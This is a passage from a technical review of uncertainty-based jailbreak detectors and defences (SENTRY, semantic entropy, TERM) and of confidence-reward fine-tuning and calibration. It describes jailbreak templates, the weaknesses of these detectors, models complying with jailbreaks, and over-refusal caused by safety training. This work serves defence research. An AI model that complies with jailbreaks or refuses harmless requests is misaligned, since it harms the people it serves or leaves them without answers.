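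The researchers expected low scores for harmless prompts, which the model answers confidently, and for plain harmful requests, which it refuses confidently. They expected high scores only for jailbreaks that get an answer, because safety training gives the model little practice at such answers. They tested 50 prompts of each kind. The middle columns below give the average of the middle half of each group's TokenSAR scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of successful attacks that the detector flags), and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3 1B is a small model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content.

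| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | F1, SENTRY | F1, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | – | – |

On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful attack with a precision of 0.72, while Llama Guard caught half of them with a precision of 0.86. The comparison disadvantages Llama Guard, which had to judge replies cut off after ten tokens and, as Rubenbauer and colleagues note, needs much more text than that. The weighting helps on most models but not all; on Llama 2, plain length-normalised entropy also scored 0.84.

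On Vicuna, jailbreaks scored slightly lower than harmless prompts. Vicuna has had little safety training and seems to have answered most plain harmful requests too, so there was little conflict to detect. Falcon3 refused all 50 jailbreaks, so there were no successful attacks to find. Its confident refusals scored lower than its answers to harmless questions. In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, SENTRY's F1 for successful attacks was 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3, compared with 0.81 on Llama 3 8B.

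Rubenbauer and colleagues describe SENTRY as "attack-agnostic", but the evidence for this is thin. Their tests used a single jailbreak template, wrapped around 50 different requests, for most models and another template for Llama 2. The main template combines a character without rules, randomly inserted words and a request to reply in code. Such a prompt is likely to make the reply less predictable whatever the user wants. Without a control that puts harmless questions in the same template, we can't tell how much of the rise in TokenSAR comes from a safety conflict and how much from the strange format.

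A result from a reasoning model adds to this doubt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a TokenSAR score of 0.81 on jailbreaks, and the upper and lower quartiles were also 0.81. Scores that uniform suggest the model opened nearly every reply with the same stock words before addressing the request. Ten tokens may be too few for a model that reasons before answering.

Both methods also need token probabilities. Rubenbauer and colleagues cite OpenAI's API as a source, but OpenAI's newest models no longer return them.

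### False alarms when attacks are rare

SENTRY sets its threshold at the third quartile of the harmless prompts' scores. A developer can therefore set it without running any attacks, but the detector will flag about 25% of harmless prompts by design, because a quarter of them score above the threshold.

The false alarms did not look too bad in the small test because one prompt in three was a jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, the detector caught all 50 attacks with a precision of 0.72, which works out to about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts. Attacks are much rarer in real traffic. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 25% of harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag all 100 attacks and 24,975 harmless prompts, so only about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

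If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. Free Jailbreak Detection's rate is also much higher than that. At one threshold that Chen and colleagues report for Llama2-7B, it caught 93% of AutoDAN attacks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts, so about 0.7% of its flags would be right.

The false-alarm rate may be higher than 25%. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 other harmless prompts on Llama 3 8B, the third quartile was 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the 50 prompts that set the threshold. The average score of the larger set was 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag around half of it, although the researchers conclude that the small sample generalises fairly well. Raising the threshold to 0.34 would bring false alarms back to a quarter but would also miss about a quarter of the jailbreaks,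 whose lower quartile was 0.33.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi examined five production classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, and found that none offers a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first stage. If SENTRY passes only flagged replies to a slower, more accurate classifier, that classifier handles a quarter of the traffic. Blocking the flagged replies instead would leave one in four harmless users without an answer.

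### When every refusal reads the same

Semantic entropy is another way to look for conflict in the response. A model with conflicting tendencies to refuse and comply might refuse on some runs and comply on others, and the sampled replies would then fall into several groups of meaning. The method needs only text, so it would work on commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) report a test of this idea in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the hypotheses and planned the experiments, and Claude Code ran them and wrote the resulting paper, *The Consistency Confound*. Trehan and Chopra put the AI's share of the experimental design, analysis and writing at 95% or more. The paper appeared under Trehan's name in 2025 at Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

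The test gave Llama and Qwen models harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts, and simpler measures of how much the replies varied did better. Between 73% and 97% of the misses happened because the model refused every time in nearly identical words. The replies then form one group, so the entropy is close to zero and the detector classifies the prompt as safe. Better safety training makes this more common, and training that rewards low-entropy refusals would presumably make it even more common.

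There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The AI system set out to show that semantic entropy works as a detector. When that failed, it made the project a study of that failure and wrote new hypotheses, so some hypotheses came after the first results. It also did not notice degenerate outputs until a person stepped in. It tested only one variant of semantic entropy, which grouped replies by the similarity of their vectors instead of checking whether they entail one another.

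But the central finding doesn't depend much on those details. Ten identical refusals have a semantic entropy of zero by definition, and safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Yigit and colleagues added a safety judgement to semantic entropy for much the same reason.

### What counts as a missed jailbreak

SENTRY and *The Consistency Confound* reach seemingly opposite results, mostly because their detectors had to catch different things. SENTRY finds that jailbreaks raise uncertainty in the response, whereas *The Consistency Confound* finds that an uncertainty score misses nearly all harmful prompts.

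In the semantic entropy study, every harmful prompt counted as a positive case, including those that the model refused. Rubenbauer and colleagues counted only the prompts that got an answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts in the same words and answers the other 10 with unusual uncertainty, and a detector flags just those 10. The detector has caught every successful attack but missed 90% of the harmful requests.

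Detecting successful attacks is more useful to a developer who wants to prevent harmful replies, because a model that consistently refuses has already done what the developer wanted. Someone looking for users who keep probing a system would be more interested in harmful requests, including refused ones. A confident refusal is then useful evidence, and a simple search for refusal phrases would find many of the cases that semantic entropy misses. *NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) also uses the regularity of refusals. Its detector compares each response with the expected safe behaviour and looks for responses that don't fit.

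The choice of target does not explain all of the semantic entropy detector's misses. If it misses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 80% of the misses are uniform refusals, 72 of the prompts did no harm. The detector missed the other 18 for some other reason, and some may have been successful attacks.

TokenSAR measures how unpredictable the words of one reply are, while semantic entropy measures how much several replies differ in meaning. A jailbreak that works every time can produce unusual wording but the same harmful content on each run, which would give a high TokenSAR score and a semantic entropy of zero. Neither score will be high for a model that complies both consistently and fluently. Mistral comes close to this in Rubenbauer and colleagues' tests. By their keyword search, it answered 62% of plain harmful requests, yet its average TokenSAR score on these was 0.14, barely above the 0.12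 for harmless ones. The search probably overstates how often Mistral complied, because the model has no standard refusal phrase.

Chen and colleagues' results seem to cover mostly successful attacks. For instance, they left out AdvPrompter on Llama 2 because too few of its attacks worked to give stable figures. Free Jailbreak Detection is similar to SENTRY in this respect. Both methods depend on the model having enough safety training to show uncertainty, so they are least useful on models with little safety training, which most need protection.

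Researchers have so far done little testing of how these detectors hold up against attackers who adapt to them.

### Using entropy to steer the reply

Entropy can also guide changes to the reply while the model is writing it. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the entropy of the model's attention. Each layer of the model has several attention heads working in parallel. When the model processes a token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. The entropy of those weights is low if most of the weight falls on a few tokens and high if it is spread over many. This differs from token entropy, which describes the model's predictions.

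The level of attention entropy is a poor sign of danger, because some harmless prompts lead to broad attention and some attacks to narrow attention. TERM therefore compares each reply with its own prompt:

ΔH_t = H_t − H_base − δ

H_base is the average attention entropy at one layer over the last part of the prompt, H_t is the same average over the most recent tokens at step t of the reply, and δ is a margin that allows for small increases. The method then divides ΔH_t by its typical recent size and passes the result through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a number η_t between 0 and 1. A running average carries the signal from one token to the next:

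C_t = ρ C_{t−1} + (1 − ρ) η_t

With ρ close to 1, one unusual token has little effect, but attention that stays diffuse for many tokens pushes C_t up. The last step turns C_t into a scaling factor:

ω_t = 1 − β C_t, but never lower than −1

TERM multiplies the chosen layer's update to the hidden states of recent tokens by ω_t. If β is 2 and C_t is 0.3, ω_t is 0.4 and the layer adds 40% of its normal update. If C_t rises to 0.75, ω_t is −0.5 and the layer subtracts half of the update.

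Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, it stopped at least 97% of attacks on Llama and on Qwen. On all three models, it stopped more attacks than the seven defences they compared it with, and it refused fewer of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in two standard test sets.

TERM uses entropy in a way that suits a weak signal. Dang and colleagues say that C_t is not a label of harmfulness, since harmless replies can also show a lasting rise in attention entropy. A false alarm in SENTRY can make a user lose the whole answer, while a mild one in TERM only weakens part of one layer's contribution and the model carries on writing. False alarms are therefore much less damaging in TERM, though a strong one could still spoil a good reply.

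The reason TERM works is less clear. Many defences of this type push the hidden state in a direction that researchers have already linked to refusal. TERM instead only weakens or reverses what the layer was about to add, so its formula doesn't explain why the model should refuse rather than give a different harmful answer. The case for TERM so far rests on test results. Like the probes and entropy trends that work on the prompt, it needs access to the model's internals, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

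## Using low uncertainty as a reward in fine-tuning

Developers can also use a model's uncertainty to train it. Reinforcement learning normally needs human raters, an answer key or some other way to determine which answers are good. In 2025, several research groups used the model's own confidence as the reward instead, so they could train on questions nobody had answered. This assumes that a model's more confident answers are more often right. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, a detector that relies on this assumption misses the error, but training on the model's confidence makes it more likely to repeat the error.

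### The training loop

Most of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question, usually between four and twelve.
2. Give each answer i a reward r_i.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and the others less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting version.

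With an answer key, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With token entropy, the reward for an answer of T tokens is

r = −(1/T) Σ H_t

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t. Suppose four answers have average entropies of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 nats. Their advantages are +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. These would be the same if all four answers were wrong, so the most confident wrong answer would become likelier.

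The reward for low entropy over meanings is the share of the group that gives the same answer:

r_i = (number of answers in the group that mean the same as answer i) / (number of answers in the group)

If a model attempts a sum eight times and answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, each answer's reward is its share of the attempts: 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The corresponding advantages are +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. Training then makes 12 more likely, so the semantic entropy falls from its initial 0.90 nats. A simpler version, majority voting, gives a reward of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Another common reward, self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability.

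### Results on reasoning tests

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested the token-entropy reward under the name RENT. They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in per cent after training with different rewards:

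| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct answer format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Majority voting | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Low token entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

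RENT has the highest average, but its lead over majority voting depends on AIME, which has only 30 questions. Random rewards also produced about a third of RENT's gain, perhaps partly because of the training algorithm, GRPO. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good actions, and it favoured whichever one the model already preferred. GRPO may therefore make a model more confident even when the reward contains no information.

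For every benchmark except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test questions, without the answers, so their results mostly show how well a model can adapt to a known set of questions. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, Mistral gained 11 points and the other five models gained about one point or less.

The researchers also measured how strongly confidence in different parts of a response correlated with accuracy. The correlation was much higher for the last part than for the first. Confidence in the final answer's tokens alone predicted accuracy poorly, probably because the preceding reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

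In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single question, which asked for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. They adjusted the parameters directly to lower token entropy, without sampling rewards. After ten steps, the model's average score on six mathematics, logic and coding benchmarks had risen from 29.2 to 51.1.

That result is less general than it sounds. Gao and colleagues call the question unlabelled, but they needed an answer key to choose it, because they looked for questions the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The average score could also differ by a factor of two between runs with identical settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the average on four mathematics benchmarks from 23.6 to 24.3 at best. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link such divergent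 findings to how well a model already suits the task.

In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present EMPO, the most direct test of semantic entropy as a reward. They trained on 20,000 mathematics questions without answers and tested on different ones. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% it reached when trained by the same algorithm with an answer key.

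### Better reasoning or better formatting

These benchmarks usually require the final answer in a particular format, such as inside a box, and a program marks anything else wrong. A model that has had no instruction tuning often ignores the format, so its starting score can be far below its ability. EMPO's results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, show how much this matters. Here are the accuracies of three base models in per cent:

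| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five examples in the prompt | Trained with EMPO | Trained with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

The smallest model initially scored below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. EMPO training multiplied its accuracy by five, but putting five worked examples in the prompt instead did slightly better. EMPO beat this prompting by 3 and 7 points on the larger models, so a better prompt could also produce most of their gains. The same is true of training with an answer key on these questions.

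Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated format from correctness for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. They counted right answers whether or not the model had put them in the required format:

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

An ordinary test counts only the first column of answers and would report an improvement of 28 questions after 20 steps. In fact the model solved two fewer problems than before. After 40 steps it solved 30 fewer, although the ordinary score was back where it began. (The study prints 235 right answers for step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

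Prabhudesai and colleagues tried to rule out formatting as the cause of the gains by training the same models with a reward for correct format alone. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaged over all 30, accuracy rose by 5.7 points with RENT and 2.8 points with the format reward, so formatting could account for about half of the gain. They write that the two Qwen mathematics models started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, but in their table both models scored 74% or more on MATH500 before training.

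Starting scores for the same model also differ between studies. Gao and colleagues report 53.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, while the EMPO study reports 64.8% on its MATH benchmark. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, three of them about confidence rewards, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. This makes the size of the reported gains hard to trust, though the gains may still be real, because better testing might raise the trained models' scores too.

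Some of the remaining gain is probably real but limited. Zhang and colleagues gave EMPO's model and its base model the same number of attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained model did better with a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds the base model caught up and sometimes overtook it. The training made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally.

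### Why longer training undoes the gains

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a model over many rounds. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but it still pushes the probability towards 1 as long as the same answer stays the most common. He and colleagues extend the analysis to the other confidence rewards.

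They then observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the model's answer was right. It corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. The model's confidence in its answer rose even when that answer was wrong.

Training curves from He and colleagues show the same process on a larger scale. They trained the model on about 17,000 problems with majority voting. At first, its accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a model trained with an answer key. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, because its sampled solutions increasingly agreed on wrong answers. They tried different batch sizes, sampling temperatures, penalties and group sizes, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes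 through the data.

The way a model fails depends on the reward:

- Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and self-certainty declined more gradually. Self-certainty stayed stable whatever the group size, but it also brought little improvement.

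Performance peaks and then declines in these studies, though the timing varies. In Gao and colleagues' one-question training, mathematics scores peaked at around step 10, then fell as entropy kept falling. In *No Free Lunch*, most base models peaked by about step 20. Zhang and colleagues blame the decline on the loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often have high entropy because they mark a point where the reasoning could change direction. With fewer of these words, the model is less likely to reconsider a bad start. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of such words fell by more than a third over 80 steps.

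Small training sets seem to avoid the collapse. Over 600 training steps, He and colleagues' model stayed stable when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. Its scores on other tests rose even after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The researchers think a small set changes the model only locally, and they measured a smaller shift in its predictions. The size of the training set may explain why RENT improved instruction-tuned models while *No Free Lunch* found little benefit for them. Four of RENT's five training sets had 500 questions or fewer, whereas *No Free Lunch* used 7,500.

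One result from He and colleagues is hard to explain by sharpening alone. On a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% accuracy after majority-vote training, while a majority vote among 1,024 answers from the original model reached only 50.8%. If training only made the model repeat its most common answers, its accuracy could not exceed that of a majority vote among many answers from the original. Training on one problem can evidently change the answers to others, an effect that the formula for a single question leaves out.

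Researchers are still proposing new internal rewards. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) uses the size of the model's gradients as the reward, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) applies internal feedback selectively.

### Keeping the model exploring

Much other work on reinforcement learning tries to stop entropy from falling. A model learns from the answers it samples, so if it always produces the same solution, it never finds a better one. In a simplified model of training, the change in entropy after one step is approximately

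ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a (choosing a particular token), A(a) is its advantage and η is the step size. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, and rises when unlikely tokens do. A confidence reward favours likely tokens by design. A reward based on an answer key often favours them too, because a good model's most likely tokens usually lead to right answers, so entropy can also collapse in ordinary training.

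In 2025, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula R = −a exp(H) + b to this trade-off for training with checked answers. R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.8, performance is 0.53 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.64 at 0.5 nats and 0.70 at zero. Under this formula, performance improves only as entropy falls, so it can't improve further once entropy reaches zero.

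The most direct remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward for correct answers:

r_total = r_correct + αH

The constant α sets the size of the bonus. RENT uses the opposite sign and has no term for correctness. Both signs can help because they address different problems. Briefly rewarding confidence helps a base model that rambles and misses the required format, while a model in long training needs enough variety in its outputs to keep finding new solutions.

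Other methods protect unlikely tokens. GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a fixed proportion in one update, often 20%. A probability of 0.5 can then rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. DAPO, a training system that Yu, Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, raises the upper limit without changing the lower one, so the probabilities of rare tokens that lead to right answers can grow faster.

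Such measures help less with confidence rewards. In He and colleagues' experiments, sampling at a higher temperature delayed the collapse with three of the four certainty-based rewards, and a stronger penalty for changing the model barely helped with majority voting. EMPO limits the push towards certainty by skipping questions on which the model's entropy is very high or already low. But no setting identifies which of the model's confident answers are wrong.

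The order of training also matters. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with an answer key improved a model that had first gone through entropy minimisation. The reverse order made the model worse, with one model's score falling from 44.1 to 39.1 when entropy minimisation followed training with an answer key. A confidence reward therefore seems best suited to a short first stage, before training with an answer key.

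### Rewarding confident refusals

A reward that makes a model give the same response repeatedly may be better suited to safety, where developers want the same refusal every time. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao et al., October 2025) proposed Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), which relies on refusals having lower token entropy than harmful replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.48 nats for refusals and 1.16 nats for harmful replies. SIRL samples replies in groups of four and, like RENT, rewards each reply by its negative average token entropy. If one of the four is a refusal, it will usually have the lowest entropy, so training will make it more likely.

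Training used about 15,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, but none of its replies or labels. The choice of prompts still reflects some human judgement, since people assembled the dataset for safety training. On a random collection of user requests, the same reward would favour the most predictable replies.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models against 20 kinds of jailbreak. Defence success is the percentage of attacks that fail. AlpacaEval, a test of conversation quality, compares each model's replies with those of its original version, so a score of 50 means no change.

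| Model | Defence success | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 → 99.1 | 49.0 → 51.2 | 59.1 → 61.0 | 50.0 → 51.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 → 100.0 | 42.2 → 41.4 | 45.1 → 45.1 | 50.0 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 → 98.7 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 51.8 → 53.0 | 50.0 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 → 99.9 | 77.6 → 78.6 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 50.0 → 47.7 |

General ability changed little, although conversation quality fell slightly on both Qwen models. Most of these attacks were written against another model, but Shen and colleagues also ran three that adapt to the model under test. Against the strongest of the three, a random search for effective wording, the defence success rate on the Qwen models was between 71% and 89%, although the paper's main claim is a rate above 89%.

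SIRL's gain depends on its confidence reward and isn't just a side effect of the algorithm. On Llama-3.1-8B, random rewards left defence success almost unchanged at 85.2%. Rewarding high entropy lowered it to 72.1% and also reduced mathematics and coding scores. Minimising perplexity did nearly as well as SIRL, at 98.7%.

Too much training causes over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics scores rose and then fell as the model began to refuse ordinary questions, so Shen and colleagues stopped training at 30 steps. Weakening the penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original raised defence success to 99.7%, but general reasoning fell by 5.6 points and coding by 3.7.

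The main results do not measure over-refusal directly. A model that refused everything would score 100% on defence, and tests of mathematics and coding contain few questions that sound dangerous. The harmless prompts in JailbreakBench would be a better test. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that over-refusal is common in safety training, and trains a model to reason through ambiguous requests before deciding. SIRL does not reward that kind of judgement. If a refusal is the most predictable reply to a harmless question, the training will reinforce it.

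### When the starting model is confidently unsafe

The method depends on prior safety training, which all four of Shen and colleagues' models had. If a model complies with harmful requests more confidently than it refuses them, the reward will make it comply more often.

The closest experiment uses majority voting instead of entropy as the reward. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five models on mathematics questions mixed with jailbreak prompts from each of three sets. In three of the 15 combinations, the model answered most of the jailbreaks harmfully at the start. Among these, the share of harmful replies rose from 82% to 94% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 90% to 88% on Llama-3-8B, and fell from 74% to zero on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

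An unsafe starting model did not always get worse. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to how the method counts votes. It compares the ends of the replies, and refusals tend to end alike while harmful replies end in different ways. If 16 of 64 replies are refusals with the same ending and the other 48 each have a different ending, refusal gets the most votes with only a quarter of the total.

Rewarding low entropy could favour refusals in a similar way, since a refusal only needs to be the most confident reply in its group, but the model has to produce one first. If it refuses 20% of the time, a group of four contains at least one refusal 59% of the time. At a 2% refusal rate, that falls to 8%, and most training steps only compare harmful replies. Some models also show little uncertainty when they comply with harmful requests, as Mistral seemed to in Rubenbauer and colleagues' tests.

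Harmless training data can also make models less safe. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions, the three models they report on became more likely to answer jailbreak prompts harmfully. The researchers suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general. Mixing in jailbreaks also reduced the gain in mathematics by 1.5 to 14 points compared with training on mathematics alone.

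A developer can check for the main danger before training by sampling replies to harmful prompts, having people or a separate classifier label them, and comparing the entropy of refusals with that of harmful replies. This requires some of the labels that SIRL was meant to avoid, but far fewer than ordinary safety training. The developer needs to repeat the check during training because each update changes the confidence on which the reward is based.

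## Fine-tuning and the accuracy of a model's confidence

Fine-tuning changes a model's confidence even when nobody rewards confidence directly. A pretrained model's token probabilities estimate how often each token comes next in text like its training data. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities so that the model chooses tokens that earn reward, and the probabilities that earn the most reward differ from the ones that best estimate those frequencies.

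Suppose that, for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model gives A a probability of π. Pretraining minimises the average negative log-probability of the right answer, −0.6 log π − 0.4 log(1 − π). This is lowest at π = 0.6, where it is 0.67 nats, and rises to 1.85 at π = 0.99. A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π), which is highest at π = 1. Training on that reward pushes the model to answer A every time, and the probability it gives A is then a poor estimate of how often A is right.

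### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have known for several years that fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4, notes that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but become less so when trained on human preferences, even when their accuracy improves.

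Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining also calibrates whole answers. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where this share is 70%, it could reduce its training loss by making its most common answer slightly less likely on those questions, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will divide among the groups. It also applies only to training that minimises the negative log-probability of the target text.

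Results from more than 650 tests, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly fit this account. Base models that answered briefly were well calibrated at every size, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Written reasoning also made calibration worse, since a model can rarely predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

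Preference training often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Its loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the sigmoid function, Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and β is a constant. The loss is 0.31 when βΔ is 1, 0.13 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. It never reaches zero, so increasing Δ always lowers it further, even if the model has no information about the facts in either reply.

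*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Calibration error, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
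|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

When a model's confidence is accurate, no more than 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence are wrong. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the tuned models do.

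The finding that tuning makes models more overconfident is more secure than its details. Accuracy falls by roughly ten points after tuning in the main results but rises by about as much in the appendix. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' parameters, but their own figures don't support this. When they replaced the chat format with the kind of plain prompt given to base models, the increase in confident errors shrank by about half for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Developers should therefore test calibration with the prompt format that users will get.

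Another experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B at each stage of Tülu 3, a public training recipe. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example replies), 621 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 852 after reinforcement learning with an answer key. Confident right answers also increased, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions, but the share of confident answers that were wrong grew at each stage, from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%.

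Fine-tuning can also make semantic entropy worse at detecting wrong answers. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. However, Kang's team got 0.81 with GPT-4o-mini, which is also a tuned model.

Capping the gap that direct preference optimization (DPO) can create between preferred and rejected responses reduces confident errors more when training is long. After eight passes through the preference data, the cap cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559. After one pass, it cut them by only 2.4%.

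### Whether imitation preserves calibration

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so in theory it should harm calibration less than training on rewards or preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, the group-based method used with most of the confidence rewards. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the model overconfident.

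That second study also suggests why reinforcement learning can't easily fix the problem. When a model reasons before deciding, the token that states its decision almost always has a probability close to 1, whether the decision is right or wrong. So there are hardly any responses with a moderate probability at that token for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

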